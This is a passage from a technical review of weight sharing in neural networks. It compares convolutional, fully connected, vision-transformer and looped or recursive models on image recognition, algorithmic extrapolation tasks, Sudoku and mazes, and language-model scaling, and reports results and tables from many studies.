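A separate filter can learn the pattern only from the 1 in 64 examples where the pattern appears in its patch, while a shared filter learns from every example. The fully connected network also has to learn which numbers belong to the same patch.

Here the number of examples closely follows the number of weights. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k in the first row to their analysis of gradient descent. The theorem guarantees that sharing and local connections each reduce the number of examples by the same factor, about 27, but in Neyshabur's experiments local connections mattered far more than sharing. Real photographs differ from the model in ways that could explain this. Objects are often near the centre and cover many patches, and shifted copies of the photographs let each separate filter learn from patterns originally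 elsewhere in the image.

How much sharing matters thus depends on the task. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) constructs problems that convolutional networks can learn efficiently and fully connected ones can't, and the proof relies only on locality. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the patterns in those problems stay in fixed positions, so the result can't show any benefit from sharing.

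### Starting from a convolution

A network without shared filters can also start training with weights copied from a network that has them. D'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, rewrote a convolutional network as a fully connected one by copying its filters to every position and setting all the other weights to zero. The new network computes the same function at first, but further training can change every weight independently.

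A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, without altered copies of the photographs, reached about 72% accuracy, and an ordinary fully connected network reached 57.5%. Converting the convolutional network into a fully connected one before training it gave 62.5%. Converting it after about 20 passes through the data gave slightly higher accuracy than leaving it convolutional throughout.

The converted networks stayed close to convolutions. Connections outside the original patches accounted for at most 8% of the weights' norm, compared with 97% in the ordinary fully connected network, and the copies of each filter hardly changed. In the most successful networks, the new connections formed faint outlines of objects. These connections were useless on their own but improved accuracy when combined with the filters, so strict sharing had excluded helpful connections.

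A converted network has as many weights as an ordinary fully connected one, but a code that exploits near-copies could describe it in far fewer bits. D'Ascoli and colleagues didn't measure this. Their results show that two networks with the same architecture can reach quite different solutions depending on where training starts. They conclude that the convolutional restrictions help mainly early in training, by keeping the network away from solutions that generalise badly.

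The gain over the convolutional network may come from the learning rate, which was ten times lower for the converted networks. Similar results with Adam, and with a larger network on CIFAR-100, make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the converted networks began with local connections as well as equal filters. D'Ascoli and colleagues suggest removing only the sharing as a next step. They also cite a theoretical result that sharing has no effect on Bayesian learning in infinitely wide convolutional networks, although it helps considerably at ordinary widths.

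### Vision transformers and larger data sets

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as if they were words. Attention can combine information from any two patches, even in the first block, and the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

Vision transformers remove most of the locality of a convolution but keep much of the sharing, because every patch goes through the same weights. Their success is therefore evidence that networks can do without built-in locality, but it provides little evidence about whether they can do without shared weights.

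Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and ResNets on random subsets of a collection of 300 million images. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million or more it did better. The transformers learned some of the missing structure from the data. Their learned codes for position were similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column, and parts of the early attention layers attended mostly to nearby patches.

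The Occam bound roughly shows why the amount of data matters. Suppose a network without built-in structure needs an extra million bits to describe what it has learned about the layout of images. With the 50,000 examples of CIFAR-10, those bits alone would raise the limit on the gap to 3.2, which is uninformative. With 300 million examples, they would raise it to only 0.04. The networks here have far too many weights for the bound to be informative under a simple code, but a fixed saving in bits should matter less as the amount of data grows.

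Fully connected networks have neither shared filters nor local connections, so comparing them with convolutional networks tests the effect of removing both. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 alone and got 75.4% accuracy, while a ResNet, which is convolutional, got 93.2%. A larger fully connected network reached 94.2% after they first trained it on 12 million other images. On ImageNet, the larger network reached only 43.3% even with this extra training, while a ResNet without it reached 69.7%, though the ResNet had the advantage of higher-resolution images.

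These results depended on altered copies of the photographs. After the same preliminary training, a smaller fully connected network reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with the altered copies and 69.9% without them. So the researchers' knowledge of which changes leave a label correct, supplied through the data, partly replaced the built-in structure.

Convolution doesn't seem to hurt performance when data are plentiful. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that a modernised convolutional network competes well with leading vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. The best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, using about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. Published transformers had reached 90.2% to 90.5%, using an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips.

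Ebtekar and colleagues observe that methods with weaker built-in structure have largely replaced convolutional networks. Smith and colleagues report results suggesting that higher accuracy isn't the main reason. They mention a practical reason, that transformers can use similar components for images and other kinds of data.

Convolution still has an advantage when data are scarce. *X-Distill* (2026), a paper on robot control, attributes its continued use in medical diagnosis and factory inspection to locality and weight sharing, which reduce the data needed. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) reports that in earlier comparisons convolutional networks did better with limited data, while transformers usually did better with enough data.

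Engineers can also give a transformer some of the structure of a convolutional network. *IBiT* (2025) adds learned masks that make attention behave more like convolution, and reports significantly higher accuracy on small data sets. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes DeiT, an earlier transformer designed to need less data, which learned partly from the outputs of a trained convolutional network.

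Outside image recognition, built-in structure can remain an advantage across the full range of data set sizes tested. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) compares a plain transformer with EquiformerV2, a network that builds in the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. EquiformerV2 had a substantially lower loss at every data set size and number of weights tested, and its loss fell faster as the number of weights grew.

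## Looped transformers tested on longer and harder problems

Repetition is most likely to help on problems that can be solved by repeating one short step. For example, a network can work out the parity of a string by going through the digits and flipping a running answer at every 1. A looped network has to learn this step only once, and every repetition during training helps to correct the same weights. An untied network with 24 blocks that works the same way has to learn the step separately in each block, and it runs out of blocks after 24 digits.

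Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) define a class of such problems in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*. A task belongs to the class if it can be solved by repeating a fixed step a number of times that depends only on the input's length. A transformer of fixed depth must be able to perform the step, and some fixed processing may come before and after the loop. Parity and copying take n steps for n symbols, and adding two n-digit binary numbers takes n + 1. Each addition step adds the two numbers digit by digit without carrying, and separately records the carries, moved one place to the left. For 3 + 1, the pair 011 and 001 becomes 010 and 010, then 000 and 100, then 100 and 000. The first number is now 4, and the fourth and last step leaves it unchanged.

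### From small mazes to large ones

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the first looped transformer, the Universal Transformer, in 2018. Much of the later work on extrapolation used convolutional networks instead. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of easy-to-hard benchmarks, on which networks train on small problems and are tested on larger ones. One task is to compute prefix sums, which here means the parity of all the digits up to each position in a string. Another is to mark the shortest path through a maze.

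The networks repeat a four-layer block, either with the same weights each time or with new ones. This is the only difference between the two kinds of network during training. The table shows the percentage of larger problems each kind solved at equal effective depth, which is the number of layers applied in one pass, counting every loop.

| Test | Effective depth | Shared weights | Separate weights |
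|---|---|---|---|
| 40-digit strings, after training on 32 | 40 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| | 44 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| | 48 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| 13 × 13 mazes, after training on 9 × 9 | 20 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| | 44 | 29.7 | 22.5 |

Sharing weights helped, but running the shared block more times than in training helped much more, and a network with separate weights can't take these extra steps. Extra iterations raised accuracy on longer strings above 90%. On mazes, running 25 iterations instead of the 20 used in training raised accuracy from about half to over 70%.

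After too many iterations, however, these networks' answers became wrong again. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking and propose two remedies. One is recall, which gives the block a fresh copy of the problem at every iteration. The other is a training method that runs the block for a random number of iterations to get a partial solution, then trains it to reach the answer from there in another random number of iterations. This discourages the block from learning behaviour that depends on how many iterations have passed.

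With both changes, networks trained on 32-digit strings solved 97% of 512-digit strings, while the older design solved none. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. They also solved 74% of 201 × 201 mazes, using about 2,000 iterations. Without recall, every version failed on the 59 × 59 mazes, even though they all shared weights.

The training loss mattered just as much, and a shared block did not guarantee extrapolation even when a network solved nearly all small problems. When Bansal and colleagues tried a loss that penalised long running times, their networks still solved over 99% of the training mazes and 94% of 33 × 33 mazes, but no 59 × 59 mazes.

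Fan and colleagues applied the same idea to transformers. Their training data included the number of steps each problem needs, and they computed the loss only after that many loops. Because the problems varied in length, the block was trained with many different loop counts, which encourages it to learn a reusable step. The looped transformers extrapolated to longer inputs better than the other methods tested. But the step counts are information about the solution that ordinary training data doesn't include.

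### Twelve layers with one to twelve sets of weights

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, varied the amount of weight tying incrementally. Their tasks generalise prefix sums. In the S4 task, each input symbol is one of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects, and at each position the network must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The A5 task uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

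Every network in this experiment has an effective depth of 12, and its layers take their weights in rotation from between one and 12 groups. With two groups, for example, the odd-numbered layers share one set of weights and the even-numbered layers share another. The table gives the average accuracy per position on sequences of 64 symbols, twice the longest training length.

| Task | Held constant | 1 group (tied) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 (untied) |
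|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| S4 | Number of weights | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A5 | Width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| A5 | Number of weights | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The fully tied network does better than the untied one on both tasks when the two have the same number of weights, but worse when they have the same width, where the untied network has about ten times as many weights. In every row, a partly tied network with two to six groups has the best score.

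Matching the number of weights makes the untied network roughly a third as wide as the tied one, because a layer's weights grow with the square of its width. The narrower network has fewer numbers to hold its intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the A5 failures that reusing weights is necessary for learning the harder task. But at equal width, networks with three or more groups scored well above the networks that failed, so narrow layers may have caused the failures. Width mattered in another of their experiments, where a looped network of width 128 never learned to combine even two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, while one of width 256 learned to do so in 6,500 steps.

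If each weight takes the same number of bits, the matched networks have equally long descriptions. The comparison then shows that one wide block used 12 times worked better than 12 narrow blocks with the same total description length. It doesn't show that a shorter description helps, and in the equal-width rows the network with the shorter description did worse.

None of these networks handled the longer sequences well. A score of 0.32 on S4 corresponds to solving the first 19 positions and guessing the other 45, and the scores of 0.05 on A5 correspond to solving two positions. Fixing the depth at 12 also kept the tied networks from using extra loops. In a separate test, looped networks with a two-layer block reached 0.66 on S4 at the same length after 24 loops.

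Each cell averages only three runs with different random seeds, and the results depend heavily on luck. When Zhang and colleagues trained looped networks on A5 with one loop per position, 8 of 22 runs succeeded and the rest never got past the second position. At that success rate, all three runs in a cell would fail about a quarter of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain why all four cells with three or more groups failed, since even nine failures in a row would have a probability below 2%. But it could easily explain the difference between 0.28 and 0.25.

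### Serial and parallel solutions

A network can combine a sequence of 64 symbols serially, from left to right, in 64 steps. It can also use a parallel scan, which combines neighbouring symbols, then results two places apart, then four, and so on, finishing in six rounds. Zhang and colleagues claim that weight tying leads transformers to learn the serial method, whereas ordinary transformers learn the parallel one.

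To find out how the looped networks reached their answers, the researchers recorded the loop after which the answer at each position stopped changing. The networks solved positions in order. Those trained with one loop per position solved one position per loop, and those trained with a quarter as many loops solved four per loop. When the researchers replaced a network's internal state at one position, only the answers at later positions got worse, which is consistent with solving the positions in order.

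This is good evidence about the looped networks. For ordinary transformers, the paper relies on a 2023 study by Bingbin Liu and colleagues, so the contrast between the two architectures rests largely on separate studies. A preference for short programs also does not clearly predict the serial method, because a parallel scan can be written as a short loop too, with the distance between the combined items doubling each round.

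Runs with the same architecture still differed widely. All four runs that started from a network that had already solved A5 learned to solve it with a different number of loops. On S5, which uses all 120 rearrangements of five objects, no run succeeded with the usual schedule of gradually lengthening sequences, but all ten succeeded after a long first stage on pairs alone. In these cases, the order of the training examples or the starting weights determined whether training found a solution that the architecture could represent.

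### Following a chain of links

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compared looped and untied transformers of the same width. Each prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a cycle through 16 nodes. The network has to name the node that is a given number of links, from one to 15, after a starting node. The looped network runs a four-layer block eight times and has 3.2 million weights. The untied network has 32 separate layers and 25.7 million weights. The table shows how many runs solved the task for all 15 distances.

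| Learning rate | Looped | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, two of five untied runs also succeeded when training applied the loss to some intermediate layers as well as the last. The untied network can therefore learn the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates.

These failures weren't caused by overfitting. Training used newly generated prompts throughout, and the untied network's training loss hardly fell in the last 70,000 of 100,000 steps. Tying helped in this experiment by making a good solution easier to find, which reduced the training error itself. The Occam bound can't explain that advantage because it concerns only overfitting.

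The number of loops also mattered. At the highest learning rate and an effective depth of 32, a 16-layer block used twice failed in every run, while blocks of eight, four and two layers succeeded in at least four of five. Unlike the untied networks, the looped ones received a learned signal identifying each loop, and their blocks' output weights started at zero. Without the signal, three of four runs still succeeded. The zero starting weights may account for part of the difference between the two types of network, because no untied network had them.

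Sesodia and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict each intermediate node from the network's internal state. In most looped runs, the probes detected the nodes in order, at about one link per loop. A network with only four loops for eight links followed several links per loop. In untied networks that solved the task, the probes usually detected the intermediate nodes only in the last quarter of the layers.

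One looped network went forward through all 12 links to reach a node only four links away in the other direction. The forward rule takes longer to run, but it works for every distance without a special case. When the researchers copied in the internal state from a prompt with a different starting node, networks completed the walk from that node, which shows that they used the intermediate results.

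All of these tests used distances seen in training, and Sesodia and colleagues didn't try extra loops on longer chains. Even learning longer chains was difficult. With 32 nodes and a learning rate of 0.0003, one looped run solved distances of up to six links. The other two looped runs solved one link at most, and all three untied runs solved only one.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Repeated computation also helps with puzzles such as Sudoku, although the network isn't given the steps. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which applies one two-layer network repeatedly to a proposed answer and a set of working notes. TRM updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and runs this sequence three times, for an effective depth of 42 layers. It can repeat the whole process up to 16 times, and during training its answer is compared with the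 correct one after each round. TRM simplifies the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has separate networks for the two kinds of update.

The table compares versions trained on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and tested on 423,000 others.

| Version | Weights (millions) | Effective depth per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5 | 42 | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 10 | 42 | 82.4% |
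| Four layers, fewer repetitions | 10 | 48 | 79.5% |
| Two layers, fewer repetitions | 5 | 12 | 73.7% |
| Two layers, more repetitions | 5 | 72 | 84.2% |
| HRM | 27 | 24 | 55.0% |

At similar depths, doubling the number of weights reduced accuracy by five to eight points, and more repetition helped only up to a point. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion reduces overfitting but says there is no theory to support this. The Occam bound doesn't provide one when the weights are encoded with a simple code. At 16 bits per weight and 1,000 examples, it limits the gap to 200 for the smaller network and 283 for the larger ones, which is uninformative.

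Other kinds of weight sharing did not always help. Using the same weights for the input table and the output layer made generalisation much worse. The best Sudoku network replaced attention, which shares weights across positions, with a layer that has separate weights for each pair of cells. This raised Sudoku accuracy from 74.7% to 87.4%, but the same change reduced accuracy on 30 × 30 mazes from 85.3% to zero.

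In *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models*, Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026) tested weight tying more directly by giving each step of TRM's inner loop its own weights. Sudoku accuracy fell from 84.1% to 69.8%. The result comes from a single run, and the outer loops still reused every weight 48 times, compared with 336 times in the original model.

Their results also support the earlier point that tied weights need more precision. Rounding the weights to four bits lowered the tied network's accuracy by 5.6 points, but the partly untied network's by only 0.9. Counting weights alone therefore overstates how much tying shortens a description, though the tied network was still more accurate after rounding.

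### How much the recursion contributes

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained TRM alongside a non-recursive network and their own new recursive model. In the Game of Life task, the network has to apply a fixed rule to a grid of cells a given number of times. In the arithmetic task, it has to fill in the missing operators in a sum. In ARC-AGI-1, it has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

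| Task | No recursion | TRM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Mazes | 8.0% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Arithmetic, results larger than in training | 7.5% | 36.2% | 71.2% |
| Game of Life, new patterns or more steps | 7.5% | 7.1% | 65.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 33.5% | 44.6% | 59.5% |

The Game of Life is a nearly ideal case for repetition, yet TRM did no better on it than the network without recursion. The new model also loops, but it limits how much each step can change the internal state and uses a different training procedure. Such details can matter more than the loop itself. On arithmetic, changing only which repetitions the training corrections passed through raised accuracy from 18% to 71% on answers larger than those in training. The version that scored 18% was the more accurate of the two on answers within the training range, at 99.6%.

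On ARC-AGI-1, several analyses suggest that recursion contributes little. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a released version of TRM reached 38.25% accuracy after the first recursion step and 40.5% after the fourth. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added 10.75 points. Training with recursion may still have helped the network learn a good first step. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary, the ARC Prize Foundation had reached a similar conclusion about HRM. Recursion within a round raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0%, while correcting the answer over several rounds raised it from 19% to 39%.

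Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that accuracy fell to zero when they replaced a puzzle's identifier with a wrong or blank one. The network uses the identifier to look up a learned list of 512 numbers, and each altered copy of a puzzle has its own list. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, the lists could hold about 490 million numbers in total. That is 70 times the 7 million weights usually quoted for TRM, a count that leaves out the lists.

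### Too many loops and too much length

Overthinking also affects looped transformers. Zhang and colleagues ran trained networks for different numbers of loops and measured the accuracy per position.

| Task and length | 8 loops | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, 32 symbols | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| S4, 64 symbols | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Addition modulo 60, 32 symbols | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
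| S5, 64 symbols | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The S4 and addition networks had trained with about eight loops for 32 symbols. They improved or held steady at first, then got worse, and the addition network lost nearly all its accuracy. The S5 network, which had trained with one loop per symbol, was still improving at 48. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting the number of loops to the input's length divided by the number of positions the network solves per loop. On an S4 network, this came close to the best possible choice.

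Looped transformers that stop at the right time still have a limit on length. On the prefix-sum benchmark, two of four looped transformers extrapolated from 32 digits to 128, getting 100% and 96% of strings entirely correct, but neither solved any string of 256. The other two failed at 64. Bansal and colleagues' convolutional networks reached 512 digits on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the convolutional networks' local connections, which protect each position from interference by distant ones. *DART* (2026) proposes another reason why extrapolation is hard, that invalid solutions vastly outnumber valid ones. It tries to overcome this by changing the training but not the recurrent architecture.

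Problems can also differ from the training examples in ways other than size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested existing maze-solving networks on mazes that differed in such ways, and the networks failed on several kinds. More varied training data fixed some of these failures but didn't improve extrapolation. A network can therefore solve mazes more than 20 times as wide as any it trained on while still relying on a feature that all its training mazes happened to share.

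## Looped language models compared at equal size and equal compute

A looped network does more arithmetic per weight than an untied one. In the 24-block example, both transformers do the same amount of arithmetic, but the untied one has 24 times as many weights. The looped network would need a block about five times as wide to have that many. Each pass through the wider block would take as much arithmetic as the whole untied network, so 24 passes would take 24 times as much.

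If every word goes through every weight, changing the width cannot match a looped network to an untied one in both size and compute. The looped network has the advantage of extra compute when their sizes are equal, and the untied network has the advantage of extra weights when their compute is equal.

This problem goes back to ALBERT, a 2019 language model that used the same weights in every layer to save parameters. It still had to run every layer, so sharing weights reduced storage but not computation. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looped language models, points out that many later evaluations also kept the number of stored weights fixed while adding loops. The gains they reported could have come from the extra compute alone.

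### Tied networks and their untied twins

In *Truncate or Not*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared tied networks with untied twins. Each tied network has a few layers that run once at the start, a middle block that runs twice, and a few layers that run once at the end. Its untied twin uses separate weights for each pass through the middle. The twin does the same amount of arithmetic per token with about 1.5 times as many weights. Xiong and colleagues also trained a wider version of each tied network on the same text.

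The table gives the number of weights, excluding those that convert tokens into numbers, and the loss on new text in nats per token. A nat is about 1.44 bits. Each loss is the average of three runs.

| Untied | Tied, same width | Tied, wider | Extra compute for the wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87M; 2.7843 | 58M; 2.7931 | 69M; 2.7668 | 15% |
| 180M; 2.5809 | 115M; 2.5982 | 146M; 2.5681 | 22% |
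| 360M; 2.4147 | 239M; 2.4272 | 289M; 2.4044 | 18% |
| 709M; 2.2565 | 471M; 2.2700 | 566M; 2.2511 | 18% |

At equal width and compute, the tied network's loss is slightly higher than its untied twin's, by 0.009 to 0.017 nats. At the largest size, the tied network gives the correct next token about 1.3% less probability on average. When the tied network is wide enough to have about 80% of its twin's weights, its loss is 0.005 to 0.017 nats lower, and it was lower in all twelve pairs of runs with matching random seeds.

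The wider network's lead depends on its extra compute. According to a formula that Xiong and colleagues fitted to their runs, enlarging the untied network to use the same extra compute would lower its loss by roughly 0.02 nats, which would cancel the lead. The wide tied network is therefore a good choice when memory is limited and the extra computing time is acceptable.

The training recipe can also affect such close comparisons. Each training step changes a looped block by the sum of the corrections from all its passes, and that change then applies in every pass. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the corrections from R passes all agree, a step can change the output up to R times as much as in an untied network of the same depth. The paper proposes a way of scaling the layers to compensate, which made almost no difference without loops but lowered the loss at every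 larger loop count tested. A recipe designed for untied networks can therefore put a looped one at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues trained each untied twin with its looped counterpart's recipe, so any bias there probably favours looping.

### What another pass is worth

Engineers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs, to predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. Xiong and colleagues did nearly 600 runs and added loops to such a law. They convert a looped network into effective parameters, which is the size of an ordinary network that would reach the same loss on the same data:

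effective parameters = weights used once + g · weights in the loop.

With T loops, the multiplier is

g = exp[ 1.112 · (1 − T^(−1.259)) ].

A block run twice is worth 1.91 separate blocks. The figure rises to 2.50 for four loops and 2.94 for sixteen, and never exceeds 3.04. Running a block sixteen times therefore takes as much computation as running sixteen separate blocks but is worth fewer than three. Xiong and colleagues assumed that there would be a ceiling, partly because extra loops add computation without adding room to store information, and estimated its height from the data.

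An earlier law by Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis, as *SMELT* summarises it, makes T loops worth T^0.46 blocks. Two loops are then worth only 1.38 blocks, but the value keeps rising with more loops instead of reaching a ceiling. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, the law with a ceiling better predicted the effect of loop counts left out of the fit. However, that law underestimates how much tying raises the loss. It predicted that the tied networks' loss would be 0.003 to 0.004 nats higher than their twins', but the actual gap averaged 0.013. If we use the actual gap in the law, two loops are worth about 1.7 blocks.

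Under the law, the best architecture depends on what is fixed. If only compute is limited, the law predicts that an ordinary network will do best at every budget, because T separate blocks always lower the loss more than T passes through one block. A network with two loops comes closest, needing about 3% more compute to reach the same loss with 32% fewer weights.

Xiong and colleagues tested this prediction by training looped and ordinary networks, each at its best size for three compute budgets. The looped networks had 27% to 32% fewer weights, and their loss was higher by 0.008, 0.004 and 0.001 nats, from the smallest budget to the largest. The last gap is smaller than its standard error. After training on 8% more text, the largest looped network, with 344 million weights, had a loss 0.007 nats lower than an ordinary network with 471 million.

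If the number of weights is fixed, for example by a phone's memory, looping becomes worthwhile once there is enough compute. When compute is limited, any extra is better used to train on more text. As compute grows, the best number of loops rises from one to two and then to four. For very large amounts of compute, the law predicts that a tenfold increase is best used for 1.7 times as many loops and 5.8 times as much text.

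These results assume that training backpropagates through every loop. To save compute, many looped models are trained by backpropagating through only the last few loops, which is called truncation. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so running eight loops and backpropagating through two takes the same compute as running four and backpropagating through all four. Using four loops without truncation gave a lower loss at all five sizes, by 0.009 to 0.028 nats. Comparisons that use truncation may therefore understate what a looped model could achieve with the same compute.

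### Matching weights and compute together

Parcae, a looped language model from 2026, is often cited as evidence for looping. Jaggi reports that Parcae with 770 million weights matched an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion after training on the same data, a saving of about 40%. But the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed, and Parcae uses more compute with each loop. Parcae also uses truncation, so a fully trained version might do better.

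A mixture of experts uses only a few of its experts for each token, so adding experts adds weights but little compute. This lets engineers match models on both weights and compute. *SMELT* matches both, as well as the size of the cache, the memory in which a transformer keeps intermediate results for earlier words. The cache normally grows with every extra pass and limits how long a text the model can handle.

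In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, so it executes 18 layers. Its width is only 1,056, to offset the extra compute. The smaller width also makes each expert smaller, so the looped model has 288 experts per layer to keep the total number of weights the same. Both models trained on the same text in the same order.

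The looped models had a lower loss at every size tested, up to 54 billion weights. Scaling laws fitted separately to the two designs imply that looping saves 6.8% to 18.0% of the training compute needed to reach a given loss. The benefit was largest on computer code and grew with the length of the text.

Besides tying its weights, the looped model is narrower, runs more layers and has more experts to choose from. The result therefore shows that a well-designed looped model can outperform an untied one at equal compute, but not how much of the gain comes from tying. The two models also have nearly the same number of weights, so their descriptions are about equally long under a simple code, and the result isn't evidence that shorter descriptions help.

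Other studies of mixtures fit the same pattern. *SMELT* reports that Lee and colleagues matched compute but not the number of weights, and that their looped mixture had a higher loss than an ordinary one. LoopMoE, which matches both, outperformed the ordinary mixture on eight of nine benchmarks with 3 billion weights and on all nine with 9 billion.

Engineers can also tie only the experts. Jaggi tested this on three current designs with up to 7 billion weights, in addition to the small experiment on a 32-layer model described earlier. Sharing experts across groups of four layers removed up to 52% of the weights with almost no effect on loss. When he used the saved weights to add experts to the tied layers, the tied models beat untied ones of the same size in all three designs.

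The table summarises the comparisons.

| Looped or tied model | Held equal with the untied model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parcae, 770 million weights | Training data | Matches a model with 1.3 billion weights |
| Two passes, same width | Compute and data | Loss 0.009 to 0.017 nats higher |
| Two passes, best size for the budget | Compute | Loss 0.001 to 0.008 nats higher |
| Mixture with all layers looped | Compute per token and cache | Higher loss |
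| Mixture with the middle half looped twice | Compute per token, weights, cache and data | Same loss with 6.8% to 18.0% less compute |
| Mixture with tied experts and more of them | Weights | Lower loss |

### Lower loss without less overfitting

A lower loss on new text could mean that a network overfits less or that it fits the training data better. In these studies the cause is nearly always a better fit, because the networks trained on little or no repeated text and so had little opportunity to overfit. The largest networks in the comparison with untied twins trained on 8.6 billion tokens from a collection of 100 billion, and the models in *SMELT* trained on up to 215 billion tokens without repeating any.

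When a network is trained on each text only once, its loss on each new batch is in effect a test loss, so the generalisation gap is close to zero for both tied and untied networks. The Occam bound therefore can't explain why one network reaches a lower loss than the other. A direct test would need to train the networks for many passes over a small collection of text, so that they could overfit.

The minimum description length principle applies here because it counts both the model and the data, but which network it favours depends on the code. In the largest pair of equal-width networks, the untied one has 238 million more weights, which take 3.8 billion bits at 16 bits each. Its advantage of 0.0135 nats per token saves only about 167 million bits over the 8.6 billion training tokens. A simple two-part code therefore strongly favours the tied network, although the untied one predicts better.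 A prequential code sends no weights, so it favours whichever network predicts better over the whole course of training.

### What looped models can store

Looping lets a network apply its weights more times, but the number of facts it can store seems to depend on how many weights it has. Jaggi cites an experiment with Ouro, a family of looped language models, in which both looped and ordinary networks memorised about two bits per weight. At that rate, the untied 24-block transformer, with 302 million weights, could store about 600 million bits of facts, and the looped one only 25 million.

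In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained networks on invented biographies to study how stored facts emerge as the network runs. The biographies covered 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people and gave each person a birth city, university, employer, field of study and birth date. The looped networks applied an 11-layer block four or eight times.

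After each loop, a small decoder predicted the facts from the network's internal state. Its score is the number of bits it saves compared with guessing. For example, the highest possible score for a birth city is 7.64 bits, the number needed to name one of 200 cities. By the last loop, the decoders recovered 94.5% to 97.5% of the available bits.

The facts became readable gradually over the loops, and more slowly when there were more facts. In networks with eight loops, the average score reached 95% of its final value after 48% of the loops for 20,000 people and after 84% for 100,000. The fractions were similar in networks with four loops, so doubling the number of loops nearly doubled how many the network took to retrieve the same facts. This suggests that the number of loops needed depends on how the network is trained. When Massoli and colleagues applied the loss after every loop and gave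 each loop its own output layer, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop.

Untied networks with 44 or 88 layers, matching the effective depths of the looped networks, retrieved most facts near their final layers. Untied networks of the same width as the looped ones reached half of their final score after 81% to 88% of their layers, compared with 23% to 65% for the looped networks. Both kinds had similar final scores, except for a much narrower 88-layer network trained on facts about 100,000 people.

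These similar scores don't contradict the two-bit estimate. The looped networks' final scores hardly fell as the number of people increased, so the networks could probably have stored more facts. The experiment shows when stored facts become available, but it doesn't test how many the networks can store.

Massoli and colleagues also examined questions that combine several stored facts, such as finding a person's employer, then the city where that employer is based, then the country. They used looped transformers that other researchers had trained on such chains. The intermediate answers became readable in the internal state in order. When they replaced the part of that state representing one intermediate answer, the later answers changed to match. If the replacement came from a different chain that had reached the same intermediate answer, the final answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of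 cases. The networks were therefore using the retrieved facts as steps towards the final answer.

In the Ouro experiments, looping didn't increase the amount stored per weight, but it preserved or improved the ability to combine facts. This helps explain why looping can look worse on ordinary text than on reasoning. *SMELT* describes a similar result by Saunshi and colleagues, whose looped models predicted text worse than untied models with equal compute but did disproportionately well on reasoning tasks. Xiong and colleagues measured only the loss on text, so they could have missed an advantage in reasoning.

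### Whether untied layers become alike

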